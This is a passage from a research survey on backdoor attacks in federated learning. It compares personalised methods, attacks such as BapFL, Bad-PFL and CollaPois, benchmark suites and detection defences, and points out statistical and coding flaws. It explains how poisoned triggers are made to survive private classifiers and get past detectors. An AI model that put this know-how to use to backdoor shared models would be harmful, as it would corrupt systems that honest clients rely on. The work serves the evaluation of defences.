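which is also the mean if the trigger works on 17.75% of images for every client. In the first case the attacker has nearly full control of 15 models, while in the second it has an unreliable trigger everywhere. A defence paper might count both as successes for the defence. The median, 5%, hides the 15 clients even more thoroughly.

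The share of honest clients whose ASR is above a threshold distinguishes the two cases. At a threshold of 50%, that share is 15% in the first case and zero in the second. But this measure needs enough test images per client. With 12 eligible images, a client whose true ASR is 40% has about a 16% chance of scoring above 50%, so a paper could report some clients as vulnerable only because their test samples are small.

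Few papers give results at this level. Khan and colleagues found that only 4% of the defence papers they surveyed evaluate clients separately.

### Full and partial sharing

How far a backdoor spreads depends on which parameters the clients share. In full sharing, clients exchange a complete model and each derives its personalised model from it. The simplest version is fine-tuning, in which each client continues to train the finished global model on its own data. With Ditto, a client trains a separate personalised model alongside the global one and pays a penalty for moving away from it:

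$$\min_{\theta_i}\ L_i(\theta_i) + \lambda\,\lVert \theta_i - \theta_g \rVert$$

Here $L_i$ is the error on client $i$'s data, $\theta_i$ is its personalised model, $\theta_g$ is the global model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller $\lambda$ allows more personalisation. pFedMe uses a similar penalty but updates the global model less often during local training.

In partial sharing, some parameters never leave the client. FedRep shares the layers that extract features from an image and keeps the final classifier private. FedBN keeps only the batch-normalisation layers private. These layers rescale the values that pass through the network, using running averages and a learned scale and shift.

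With full sharing, an experimenter can test either the global model or the personalised ones, and the results may differ widely. Fan and colleagues tested both with Neurotoxin on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Global model | Personalised models | Personalised models, penalty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditto | 95.0% | 69.0% | 10.2% |
| pFedMe | 90.3% | 77.9% | 10.9% |

Without the penalty, the personalised models have the same ASR as clean ones, so the backdoor reaches them through the penalty. Under Ditto, a paper that tested only the global model would report an ASR 26 points higher than that of the models clients use.

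### The first systematic test

Qin and colleagues ran 600 experiments with four attacks and six personalised methods: fine-tuning, Ditto, pFedMe, FedEM, FedBN and FedRep. FedEM shares several complete models, which each client mixes in its own proportions. They divided FEMNIST among 200 clients and CIFAR-10 among 100, with an alpha of 0.5. Training ran for 1,000 rounds. One malicious client took part in every tenth round and poisoned only its data. The four triggers were a small grid patch, a faint Hello Kitty picture, a faint wave pattern and edge-case images.

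Sharing the full model mostly gave no protection. On ResNet-18, the Hello Kitty trigger had an ASR of 97.5% with FedAvg and 95.6% with Ditto. Lowering Ditto's penalty tenfold reduced the ASR slightly but made training much slower. Fine-tuning didn't help either, even with 50 passes over each client's data.

pFedMe seemed to be an exception. But when the researchers doubled the number of local passes from three to six, its ASR rose by 15%. They concluded that the original setting had given the malicious client too few chances to alter the global model, and that pFedMe is vulnerable like the others.

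Partial sharing cut the ASR sharply. FedRep kept it below 20% for the Hello Kitty trigger and below 10% for the other triggers. FedBN kept it below 20% for all four triggers on ResNet-18. Neither method lowered clean accuracy, whereas the clipping, noise and Krum defences in the same study did.

Missing classes can't explain FedRep's result. A private classifier trained without any truck images will hardly ever predict "truck", with or without a trigger. But if each client's class shares come from a Dirichlet distribution with an alpha of 0.5, only about 9% of clients with 500 images have no images of a given class.

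The backdoor had reached the shared layers of FedRep. Qin and colleagues plotted the features these layers produced and found that most images with the trigger formed a single cluster. The honest clients' classifiers had never learned to connect that cluster with the target label. Fan and colleagues later confirmed this by retraining only the private layers on images with the trigger. This raised Neurotoxin's ASR under FedRep from 28.4% to 98.7%, while the same retraining left models without a backdoor at about 10%.

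### The same methods on IID data

If private layers block a backdoor because they differ between clients, they should stop blocking it when all clients have similar data. Qin and colleagues tested this with FedBN and the Hello Kitty trigger on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate was higher on IID data than on uneven data, and on ResNet-18 FedBN gave no protection.

They also tested the two parts of the batch-normalisation layers separately. Clients that kept only the learned scale and shift private were better protected than under FedBN. When clients kept only the running averages private, the ASR rose to 90% on ResNet-18. The learned parameters therefore seem to provide most of the protection.

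Fan and colleagues found an even larger effect, and found it for FedRep as well. With ten malicious clients among 100, Neurotoxin had these ASRs on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Alpha 0.5 | IID |
|---|---|---|
| FedBN | 59.5% | 92.1% |
| FedRep | 28.4% | 95.3% |

With a single malicious client and IID data, the ASR under FedRep was still 75.3%, so a private classifier gives little protection if it ends up similar on every client. This makes it hard to rely on as a defence, because the server can't observe how similar the clients' data is.

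### Simple-Tuning

Qin and colleagues based a defence called Simple-Tuning on their explanation of FedRep. After ordinary training, each client resets its model's final classifier to random parameters and retrains it for ten passes over local data, leaving the other layers unchanged. For comparison, the researchers also continued training the old classifier without resetting it. The table shows the ASR for models trained with FedAvg on CIFAR-10.

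| Network | Trigger | Before | Old classifier, trained further | Simple-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | Grid patch | 76.5% | 71.0% | 6.4% |
| ConvNet | Hello Kitty | 76.7% | 77.1% | 13.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Grid patch | 89.2% | 90.1% | 39.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Hello Kitty | 97.5% | 97.4% | 47.2% |

Further training without the random restart hardly changed the ASR, because the old classifier's response to the trigger causes no errors on ordinary images, so training on them does not correct it. Simple-Tuning also raised clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.0 points, since the new classifier fits the client's mix of classes.

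The ASRs of 39% and 47% that remain on ResNet-18 are too high to call the defence a success, and are well above those under FedRep. The difference may come from when the classifier becomes private. With FedAvg, the attacker trains the shared layers together with a shared classifier, which teaches those layers to give triggered images features like those of the target class. A new classifier that learns the target class from genuine examples will therefore also assign many triggered images to it. With FedRep, the malicious client trains the shared layers against a classifier that only it has, so other clients' classifiers may assign the resulting features to a different class.

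### Attacks on private classifiers

In *BapFL*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed an attack for partial sharing. They noted that poisoning makes the attacker's classifier drift away from honest clients' classifiers. Their attack therefore trains only the shared layers on images with the trigger, and it varies the classifier during training so that the backdoor depends less on any one version. They tested it mainly on FedPer, which divides the model like FedRep but trains both parts at once.

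BapFL worked best on MNIST, where its ASR was 94.21%. The ASR fell to 80.93% for the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST and to 58.89% for CIFAR-10. The older attacks did much worse in the same tests. On MNIST, ordinary data poisoning had an ASR of 14.4%, the divided trigger 21.9% and a scaled update 37.2%. Ye and colleagues thus agree with Qin and colleagues that a private classifier resists attacks not designed for it.

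They also tested Simple-Tuning on MNIST. It reduced the ASR of data poisoning from 14.4% to 5.1% but that of BapFL only from 94.2% to 88.7%. The new classifier had little effect on BapFL because the attack is designed to work with many different classifiers.

On CIFAR-10, the main tests shared the first six of VGG11's 11 layers. Sharing a seventh raised clean accuracy by only about one point but raised the ASR of the older attacks by more than 40 points. "Partial sharing" is therefore as vague as "non-IID". Two papers can both keep "the classifier" private and mean quite different parts of the network.

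The attack schedule favored the attackers. The server chose five of the 50 clients per round and always included both malicious ones, so 40% of the updates were malicious. With random selection, the average would have been 4%. Ye and colleagues also tried longer intervals and found that BapFL still worked when the attackers took part every eighth round but lost much of its strength when they took part every sixteenth. Random selection would bring in as many malicious updates as an attack every tenth round, which is between those two intervals. The 94.21% therefore does not show what two malicious clients among 50 would achieve under random selection.

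### The BapFL alpha sweep

Ye and colleagues varied alpha from 0.1 to 3. ASR rose steadily as the data became more even.

| Dataset | Alpha 0.1 | Alpha 0.5 | Alpha 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.82% | 94.21% | 99.96% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 35.58% | 80.93% | 99.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.25% | 58.89% | 68.27% |

They attribute the fall in ASR at low alpha to the growing differences between clients' classifiers. That is probably right, but on MNIST most of the fall could have a simpler cause, which is that some clients have no training images of the target class. Each client has about 1,200 training images. If class shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, about 46% of clients have no image of the target class when alpha is 0.1, about 6% when it is 0.5, and practically none when it is 3. If those clients' private classifiers never predict the target label, mean ASR can be at most about 54%, 94%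 and 100% at these three alphas. The measured values are 47%, 94% and 100%.

If this reading is right, BapFL worked almost perfectly at every alpha on clients that have the target class, and the lower mean at 0.1 would be a poor measure of how strongly the backdoor affects those clients. On CIFAR-10 the ASR is far below these limits, so something else must also lower it.

Clean accuracy would not reveal the missing class, because a client with no truck images in its training set usually has none in its test set either, so its accuracy doesn't fall if its model never predicts "truck". Reporting ASR separately for clients with and without the target class would show how much of the protection comes from the missing class. The difference would also matter to an attacker, who can choose a target label that most clients have.

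This is compatible with Fang and Chen's finding that uneven data raised the ASR of a global model. With private classifiers, differences between clients also make it harder for the attacker to predict how another client's classifier will respond.

### PFedBA and ten personalised methods

Lyu and colleagues tested a broader range of systems, eight with full sharing and two, FedBN and FedRep, with partial sharing. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server drew ten clients at random each round. Their attack, PFedBA, optimises the trigger so that learning the backdoor changes the model in much the same way as learning the main task. Later training on clean data should then do less to remove the backdoor.

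On CIFAR-10, PFedBA's mean ASR on honest clients was between 83.7% and 99.9%, depending on the method. It reached 99.4% with FedRep.

On CIFAR-10, ordinary poisoning had an ASR of 59.8% with FedRep, which shares only part of the model, and 43.7% with fine-tuning. On Fashion-MNIST the order was reversed, with 29.1% for FedRep and 49.6% for fine-tuning. Partial sharing was therefore safer on only one of the two datasets, so the claim that it resists simple attacks doesn't hold consistently even within one study.

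The FedBN results in this paper are hard to use. Five of the seven rows for CIFAR-10, including the no-attack row, match the fine-tuning results exactly in both clean accuracy and ASR. Two separate methods are unlikely to agree to a tenth of a point so often. The network may have had no batch-normalisation layers to keep private, which would turn FedBN into ordinary sharing, or someone may have copied the numbers. Ye and colleagues also report that FedBN gives negligible protection when malicious clients take part in every round. Fan and colleagues selected clients at random and found ASRs between 27.5% and 59.5% for older attacks. FedBN probably helps against weak attacks, but much less reliably than the first study suggested.

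### Bad-PFL

Fan and colleagues used the same number of clients and attackers, an alpha of 0.5 and ResNet10, a smaller version of ResNet-18. Their attack, Bad-PFL, generates a different faint trigger for each image. One part of the trigger imitates features of the target class, and the other disrupts the features of the image's true class. The trigger changes each pixel by at most about 3% of its range. The table gives mean ASRs on CIFAR-10.

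| Attack | FedAvg | Ditto | FedBN | FedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled update | 63.8% | 70.0% | 27.5% | 23.4% |
| Neurotoxin | 80.5% | 69.0% | 59.5% | 28.4% |
| Divided trigger | 92.4% | 76.5% | 31.3% | 15.5% |
| Bad-PFL | 99.9% | 94.1% | 82.2% | 98.0% |

If a clean model scores 10%, the divided trigger's 15.5% under FedRep corresponds to success on about 6% of eligible images. FedRep protected best against the three older attacks, but it was more vulnerable than FedBN to Bad-PFL. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because FedRep's clients share all the layers that extract features, so a trigger made of natural features works on every client.

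According to the Bad-PFL paper, honest clients learn the features behind the trigger from ordinary images of the target class, so the attack looks more like an adversarial perturbation than a planted backdoor. Two other results support this interpretation. The ASR was 94.0% with only one malicious client, and under FedRep it fell by less than one point after 45 further training steps on clean data. As with IBA, a run with only honest updates would show how much of the 98.0% ASR depends on poisoning. PFedBA needs the same check because it also optimises its trigger.

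If most of the attack success also occurred without poisoning, the result would not show that backdoors spread easily between personalised models, because that success would not depend on a backdoor spreading.

The same paper compares several attacks on FedRep models after Simple-Tuning. Bad-PFL kept an ASR of 88.8%, PFedBA 42.4% and BapFL 22.8%. (The table calls the last one "BadFL" but cites the BapFL paper.) The BapFL paper reports 88.7% after the same defence, but on MNIST and with both attackers in every round. The 22.8% comes from CIFAR-10 with random selection, so it shows how much BapFL's result depends on its original setting and is not a failed replication.

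In *DCInject*, Birhan, Wesego and colleagues (2026) alter an image's frequency components instead of adding a patch, and report an ASR of 96.83% on CIFAR-10 with partial sharing. They then applied I-BAU, a method for removing backdoors from finished models. On a VGG-16 network, their attack still had an ASR of 90.30%, and an ordinary patch had 58.56%. The patch result is more informative about partial sharing, because a simple patch still worked on more than half of the images despite both the private layers and the clean-up.

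### Which clients the backdoor reaches

A high mean ASR, like a low one, can hide differences between clients. For Bad-PFL under FedBN, Fan and colleagues give the quartiles of the clients' ASRs as 84%, 90% and 96%. The mean, 82.2%, is below the lowest quartile, so a minority of clients must have had much lower ASRs than the rest. If the mean and quartiles come from the same run, the least affected quarter of clients averaged at most about 59%. Under FedRep the differences were small, and only two clients had an ASR below 90%.

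Lai and colleagues focused on such differences. In their attack, CollaPois, all the compromised clients pull the global model towards a single model the attacker trained in advance. Because data is uneven across clients, honest updates point in many directions and partly cancel out, while the malicious ones point the same way. The researchers tested the attack on FEMNIST with 3,400 clients and on a set of tweets with 5,600, using FedAvg and two personalised methods.

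Their main result is that compromising 0.5% of clients backdoors the models of 15% of the honest clients with a success rate above 70%, despite defences on the server. On FEMNIST, 0.5% is 17 clients. The server draws 1% of all clients per round, so on average only about one round in six includes a malicious client.

The mean attack success rate (ASR) would not have shown this. One FEMNIST test ranked honest clients by the sum of their clean accuracy and ASR, and compared groups of them.

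| Group of honest clients | Mean ASR | Similarity of class mix to the attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 98.49% | 0.95 |
| Next 24% | 67.11% | 0.91 |
| Next 25% | 58.21% | 0.90 |
| Bottom 50% | 31.60% | 0.85 |

The mean over all four groups is about 47%, which describes almost none of them well. Clients whose class mix resembled the attacker's were more vulnerable, presumably because their own training moved the model in a similar direction. An attacker who knows roughly what data a client has could use this to target that client.

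Ranking clients by their results and then reporting those same results exaggerates the differences between clients. Each FEMNIST client has about 36 test images. If every client had a true ASR of 47% and the ranking used ASR alone, the top 1% would still average about 70% by chance, and the bottom half about 41%. The measured gap is wider than that, so real differences must exist, but some of the spread is probably noise. Ranking clients on half of their test images and reporting the ASR on the other half would remove the bias.

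The tweet results have a more serious problem. Lai and colleagues' ASR formula counts all of a client's test inputs, including those that already belong to the target class, and the tweets have only two classes. At their lowest alpha, 0.01, nearly half the clients would have almost nothing but target-class tweets. A clean model that classified those tweets well would give each of these clients an ASR above 70%, so finding 15% of clients above 70% would not be evidence of a backdoor. Unless their program leaves out target-class tweets, the FEMNIST results are better evidence, because FEMNIST has 62 classes and few clients have mostly the target class.

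They also report that CollaPois does better on uneven data, with a mean ASR of 83.3% at an alpha of 0.01 and 79.9% at an alpha of 100. The difference is small for two such different splits. The trend was slightly reversed for MetaFed, one of the personalised methods, in which clients learn from their neighbours' models.

### Comparing the attacker with honest clients

Another way to measure protection is to compare the ASR on honest clients with the ASR on the attacker's own model. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* does this for FedRep with four clients, one of them malicious.

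 The difference in that 2026 paper averaged only −1.7 percentage points over five runs, and it concludes that personalisation does not shield honest clients.

The comparison doesn't support such a general conclusion. The difference is also close to zero if the backdoor fails on every client, including the attacker. Honest clients may still have done better with FedRep than they would have with FedAvg, which is the comparison that matters. The mean ASR was 94.9% with FedAvg and about 63% with FedRep, but the 95% confidence interval for FedRep runs from 23.5% to above 100%. The attack succeeded in some runs and failed in others, and five runs are too few to estimate how often it succeeds.

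The statistical test has the same weakness. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* uses a two-sided Wilcoxon test and obtains a p-value of 0.875. With five pairs of results, this test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so it could not have found a significant difference at the usual 5% level even if honest clients had done better in every run.

### Personalisation as protection

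Four studies tested fixed triggers on CIFAR-10 with a private classifier. Their results range widely.

| Study | Method | Malicious share of updates | Highest ASR with a fixed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | FedRep | 1% | Below 20% |
| Ye and colleagues | FedPer | 40% | About 23% |
| Fan and colleagues | FedRep | 10% | 28.4% |
| Lyu and colleagues | FedRep | 10% | 59.8% |

The malicious share doesn't explain the order, since the study with by far the largest share has one of the lowest ASRs. The last two studies are the most alike, with 100 clients, ten attackers, random selection and an alpha of 0.5. Yet Neurotoxin's ASR was 28.4% in one and 55.9% in the other. One possible cause is the size of the trigger. Lyu and colleagues put an 8×8-pixel patch in the centre of the image, where it covers part of the object, while Qin and colleagues put a 3×3-pixel patch in a corner.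 FedRep's clean accuracy also differed by 12 points between these studies, so their networks or data splits must have differed.

Keeping the classifier private often weakens a fixed trigger when clients have different data, without the loss of clean accuracy that many server-side defences cause. This protection is a useful side effect for an operator who already wants personalised models. Relying on it as the only defence would be unwise, because its strength depends on the clients' data and on how much of the network they share, and because BapFL got past it without optimising the trigger pattern.

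The evidence that full model sharing protects against backdoors is weaker. Ditto reduced the ASR by only 2 to 4 points in Qin and colleagues' ResNet-18 tests. Fan and colleagues found a larger drop for the Neurotoxin attack, but their scaled-update attack was more successful against Ditto than against FedAvg.

A fairer test of partial sharing would run FedAvg and FedRep on the same splits, with the same fixed trigger and the same malicious clients in the same rounds. It would test both sets of models on each client's own images and on a common test set. It would then report the ASR for each honest client, along with the number of eligible images that client had and whether its training data included the target class. Repeating the runs with BapFL would show how much protection remains against an attacker who knows that the classifier is private.

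## Shared test suites and what happened when published attacks were re-run

Neurotoxin's ASR under FedRep was 28.4% in one study and 55.9% in another with nearly the same settings. Gaps like this are hard to explain when each research group writes its own code. A test suite runs many attacks and defences in one program, so an experimenter can change one setting and keep the rest fixed. But suite developers usually rewrite or adapt the original code, which can introduce errors.

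### The main suites

| Suite | Methods | Data | How attackers take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLPoison (2025) | 15 attacks, 17 defences | MNIST and CIFAR-10, each IID and with an alpha of 0.5 | All clients in every round |
| BackFed (July 2025 version) | 14 attacks, 17 defences | Images and text, mostly non-IID | Random draws, 10% malicious |
| TFLlib (2026) | Untargeted and backdoor attacks | Images, text and tables | Random draws, 1–10% malicious |
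| FederatedScope backdoor benchmark (2023) | 4 attacks, 6 personalised methods | FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 | One client every tenth round |

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced FLPoison in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*. They combined each of 15 attacks with every defence, dataset and split under two training methods, for a total of 2,040 settings. Only six of the attacks plant backdoors, and these account for 816 settings. Eight are untargeted, and one relabels training images without adding a trigger.

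The ranking of the untargeted attacks depended on the dataset. On MNIST, ALIE, which hides small changes within the normal spread of honest updates, was among the strongest. On CIFAR-10, cruder attacks that send random noise or reversed updates were among the strongest.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also found that some papers claim to use FedAvg but use FedOpt, in which the server multiplies the average update by a learning rate, with that rate set to 1. The two methods give the attacker different weight when clients hold different amounts of data, and the mislabelling hides this difference.

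Full participation keeps the number of attackers constant, which suits defences that only work up to a fixed number of attackers. Bulyan, a stricter defence related to Krum, needs at least $4f+3$ clients in a round to withstand $f$ malicious ones, so with ten clients per round it can withstand one. If the server draws those ten at random from 100 clients, ten of them malicious, about 26% of rounds include two or more malicious clients.

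Chen and colleagues built TFLlib to test attacks under more practical conditions, and found them less stable and more dependent on the dataset. In their threat model, clients differ in speed and the server drops any that miss a deadline. They object to attacks that need to see the honest clients' updates first, as several in FLPoison do, because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest client and might then miss the deadline.

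They also question a common justification for scaled updates. Some attack papers assume secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined update, so the server can't notice a single client's update that is too large. But five of the nine industrial platforms Chen and colleagues list don't offer it. BackFed assumes that the server can see each update, so its results for defences such as Krum, which compare updates, don't carry over to a system with secure aggregation.

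Qin and colleagues ran their 600 experiments with the FederatedScope benchmark code, which adds previously missing tests of personalised models. *FedSecurity* (2023) is a broader library that also covers federated training of large language models. It groups defences by when they act, for example before the server averages the updates.

Vertical federated learning, where the parties hold different information about the same people, has its own test suite. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) reports that attacks were less successful than their original papers suggested and that some also reduced accuracy on the main task.

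### BackFed's design

BackFed gives the most detailed results on backdoors in a global model. The figures here come from the July 2025 text. ICLR 2026 lists a later version, whose abstract gives no count of methods and places more emphasis on errors in published code and the time attacks take.

Dao and colleagues chose methods with public code. Seven of the 14 attacks poison only data, and the other seven also manipulate training or updates. Of the 17 defences, nine change the averaging rule, six try to detect malicious updates, one acts on the finished average, and one acts on the clients.

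| Dataset | Network | Clients | Drawn per round | Malicious clients at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| MNIST | LeNet | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| FEMNIST | LeNet | 3,550 | 30 | 355 |
| Reddit comments | LSTM | 83,293 | 100 | About 8,300 |
| Sentiment140 tweets | ALBERT | 660,120 | 50 | About 66,000 |

BackFed also supports Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, training begins with 2,000 honest rounds under FedAvg. If there is a defence, another 300 honest rounds follow with it switched on. The attack then lasts 300 rounds, followed by 300 without poisoning. Malicious clients can share models and triggers, but they don't know the honest clients' data or the server's averaging rule.

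Assuming that a fixed 10% of clients are malicious is much more demanding for the larger datasets. An attacker would have to take over ten hospitals in a network of 100, but 66,000 Twitter accounts in Sentiment140. Each malicious client also contributes less in the larger datasets. The attack on Sentiment140 lasts 200 rounds, in which the server makes only 10,000 draws from 660,120 clients, so almost every malicious client that takes part does so only once. The average client has between two and three tweets.

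The text attacks still worked. When malicious clients poisoned all their examples and scaled up their updates, the attack success rate stayed above 95% during the attack and for 200 rounds afterwards. These tests seem to have used no defence. Norm clipping would be the obvious defence to try, since it stopped the scaled attack on CIFAR-10.

BackFed trains several simulated clients at once. With 100 clients per round on CIFAR-10, this made it more than seven times as fast as FLPoison, though it used more memory. Faster runs let researchers repeat measurements more often, but BackFed's tables give single numbers without margins of error.

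### Errors in published code

While adapting the public code of earlier attacks, Dao and colleagues found what they consider errors in several programs. In the later abstract, they write that such errors "artificially inflate" the reported performance. The July text mostly leaves out the details needed to judge how serious each error is.

The most common error was adding the trigger after normalisation, the step that rescales pixel values for the network. An attacker can only alter the original image, so the program should add the trigger first. But the order doesn't always matter. Normalisation is reversible, so a patch added afterwards corresponds to a patch in the original image, as long as the original image could contain those pixel values. That patch may have a different colour from the one the paper describes.

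The order matters more if the program also crops or flips training images at random. A patch added before those steps moves around, while one added afterwards stays in the same corner and is probably easier to learn.

The most serious criticism is of A3FL. According to Dao and colleagues, its code allows poisoned images to have pixel values from −2 to 2, which they call impossible because normalised inputs must be between 0 and 1. They report that the attack became much less effective when they corrected this.

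Whether they are right depends on what "normalised" means. Many programs first scale pixels to between 0 and 1 and then standardise them by subtracting the mean $\mu$ of each colour channel and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

For the CIFAR-10 training images, this gives the following ranges.

| Channel | Mean | Standard deviation | Darkest value | Brightest value |
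|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.491 | 0.247 | −1.99 | 2.06 |
| Green | 0.482 | 0.243 | −1.98 | 2.13 |
| Blue | 0.447 | 0.262 | −1.71 | 2.12 |

If A3FL's code standardises its images this way, a limit of −2 to 2 is almost exactly right, with only the darkest blue values slightly out of range. Changing the limit to 0 and 1 would then be the mistake. It would weaken the attack by confining red values to between 0.49 and 0.74 on the original scale, about a quarter of the possible range.

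If the code only scales pixels to between 0 and 1, the charge is correct and serious, because the optimised patch could be twice as bright as white or far darker than black, which is impossible in a real image. The July text doesn't specify which kind of scaling A3FL's code uses or report ASR before and after the change. The code is public, so readers can check the scaling in the lines that prepare the images.

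Dao and colleagues' version of A3FL, which presumably includes the correction, still averaged an ASR of 96.9% on CIFAR-10. But they used ten malicious clients, while the *A3FL* paper's most striking results needed only one. Running the corrected attack with one malicious client would show how much of the original claim holds.

3DFed tested its attack against the DeepSight defence, but its code miscalculated the distances that DeepSight uses to group clients, which made malicious updates harder to detect. The error affects only 3DFed's results against DeepSight. How much it affects them may depend on the dataset, because fixing a defence that catches little anyway would hardly change the outcome. In BackFed, DeepSight caught only 10.4% of malicious updates in the fixed-pattern attack on CIFAR-10 but 93.7% on FEMNIST.

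The last error is that Neurotoxin used the same data for poisoning and testing. BackFed tests on separate images, but the July text doesn't estimate how large the effect of this overlap was.

### Attackers who share a dataset

Dao and colleagues found that Neurotoxin and Chameleon did better when all the malicious clients trained on one dataset, which they attribute to greater overlap between the malicious updates.

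A second reason may apply if the attackers pool their images, since each would then have a much more representative dataset than an ordinary client. At an alpha of 0.5, the average chi-squared distance between one client's class mix and the overall mix is 1.5, but for ten pooled clients of equal size it is about 0.15. Pooling would therefore remove most of the handicap attackers face on uneven data.

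If all attackers instead copy one client's images, their updates agree, but their data is no more representative than that client's. Comparing pooled, copied and separate data would show whether agreement or representativeness matters more. Until then, papers should report which of the three they used, because "ten malicious clients" means something different in each case.

### Detection under common settings

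Some of the clearest results from BackFed concern defences that try to detect malicious updates. The table gives their performance against the fixed-pattern attack.

| Defence | Recall, CIFAR-10 | Recall, FEMNIST | Precision, CIFAR-10 | Precision, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 26.3% | 83.0% | 26.3% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% | 42.7% | 10.7% | 29.5% |
| RFLBAT | 36.2% | 23.5% | 26.3% | 18.1% |
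| FLDetector | 20.0% | 21.4% | 40.0% | 10.6% |
| FLAME | 11.5% | 69.4% | 4.1% | 13.5% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 93.7% | 6.7% | 58.1% |

Multi-Krum was best only on CIFAR-10, although Dao and colleagues call it the best detector. DeepSight had the worst recall on CIFAR-10 but was the best detector on FEMNIST. This may be because DeepSight and FLAME sort updates into groups, which is easier with 30 updates per round than with ten. The networks and data splits also differ, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

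This version of Multi-Krum always rejects exactly as many updates as there are malicious ones, so its precision and recall are equal. A real server wouldn't know that number. Even with this information, Multi-Krum caught only 2.1% of malicious updates in the edge-case attack on FEMNIST. Rejecting the same number of updates at random would have caught about 13%, so the malicious updates must have looked more typical than the honest ones.

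FLDetector's results on CIFAR-10 are suspicious because its precision was 40.0% and its recall 20.0% against each of the five attacks. It would get exactly these figures by flagging the same five clients each time, two of them malicious. If it did this, the type of attack did not affect which clients it flagged.

The Multi-Krum figures contradict another claim in the July text, that detection fell to "near-random or ineffective levels" against A3FL and IBA, the two attacks with optimised triggers. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum caught 84.5% of A3FL's malicious updates and 81.8% of IBA's, about the same as for the fixed pattern. In each case, roughly 50 malicious updates got through during the attack, but the ASR was 12.2% for the fixed pattern, 60.5% for A3FL and 100% for IBA.

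The detector worked equally well each time, so the difference must come from how effective each attack is with 50 updates or with none.

### Why some defences did worse than no defence

In BackFed's tests of repeated attacks, several defences had a higher ASR than plain FedAvg. These are the CIFAR-10 results.

| Rule | Fixed pattern, late mean | Fixed pattern, peak | Fixed pattern, lifespan | Edge case, late mean | Edge case, peak |
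|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 rounds | 46.6% | 50.5% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 59.4% | 127 rounds | 46.8% | 51.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 94.6% | 20 rounds | 57.3% | 79.6% |
| RFA | 81.0% | 95.9% | 70 rounds | 54.0% | 78.6% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 99.6% | 30 rounds | 14.5% | 92.3% |
| Median | 59.5% | 90.9% | 6 rounds | 50.7% | 99.5% |

Under FedAvg and norm clipping, the backdoors grew to a moderate level and lasted a long time, and in the edge-case attack the peak was less than five points above the late mean. Under the other four rules, the backdoors peaked higher and disappeared sooner, and the edge-case peak was at least 22 points above the late mean.

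Unequal server learning rates, which may explain Median's results, could also explain the whole pattern. If FedAvg and norm clipping used BackFed's standard rate of 0.1 while the other four rules took full steps, 300 rounds under FedAvg would have moved the model only about as far as 30 rounds under trimmed mean. This is an inference, because the July text doesn't list the rate for each rule.

Robust Learning Rate's ASR varied more than any other rule's, even though it has a server learning rate. This may be because it reverses some updates, which could destabilise a model even at a low rate.

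The FEMNIST results don't fit this explanation well either. RFA had a higher ASR than FedAvg (99.4% against 65.2%), but its backdoor also lasted longer (156 rounds against 48). If RFA had taken steps ten times as large, honest training should have removed its backdoor much faster. Starting from a higher ASR would help the backdoor last, but 156 rounds with steps that large correspond to about 1,560 FedAvg rounds. Larger steps should also have raised Median's ASR, yet it was only 26.4%.

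Some of these defences may therefore actually help the attacker. They give less weight to unusual updates, and an honest client with unusual data can send a more unusual update than a malicious client that poisons a third of its images. If a rule effectively ignores four of the nine honest updates in a round, the malicious share rises from 10% to 17%. Scaled updates are much easier to recognise as unusual, which would explain why trimmed mean held the single-shot attack to 0.8%.

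Unequal learning rates probably explain much of the pattern on CIFAR-10 but not the results on FEMNIST. An experimenter could separate the two causes by running every rule at a learning rate of 0.1 and again at 1, with the same clients in each round, and recording how much weight the malicious updates receive. Until then, the table is good evidence that trimmed mean and RFA fail against repeated attacks, but weak evidence that they are worse than no defence.

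BackFed's advice to operators has also changed. The July version recommends a server learning rate of 0.4 to 0.6, while the later version recommends a low rate and a large pool of sampled clients.

### Single runs and missing records

Common settings don't help much if results vary widely between runs of the same experiment. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of backdoors in federated systems that detect network intrusions, first ran each test with three random seeds and later expanded to six. For a defence called RepGuard at an alpha of 0.1, the mean ASR rose from 36% to 48%. If the six runs include the original three, the new ones must have averaged 60%, 24 points higher than the first three.

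The three-seed pilot had also suggested a large, significant gap on another dataset, but the six-seed results did not confirm it. In the final results for that dataset, the advantage of a second defence, RepGuard+, was not significant (p = 0.20).

If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, the 95% margin of error for the mean of $n$ runs is

$$\pm\, t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $t_{n-1}$ is a multiplier that is larger for small samples. With a standard deviation of 15 points, which is within the range that study found, the margin is ±37 points for three runs, ±16 for six and ±11 for ten. A single run gives no estimate of $s$ at all. Many of the differences between attacks in published tables are smaller than these margins, though runs that share the same clients, data and random draws can detect smaller differences.

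When records are missing, nobody can tell whether a failed replication is due to chance, changed code or an error. *TARE* (2026) describes a failed attempt to reproduce one result from the public table of BackdoorBench, a suite for centrally trained models. The result was an ASR of 97.7% for the attack WaNet on the image set CIFAR-100. The attempt used the settings supplied, but the code version and random seed behind the original result are unknown.

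*TARE* compared 252 CIFAR-10 results in the website's table with those in the site's downloadable files and found that 26 differed, nearly all because someone had re-run one attack for the current site. The code also needed six small changes to run with a newer version of NumPy, a standard mathematical library. These changes didn't affect the results, but they show why researchers should record library versions.

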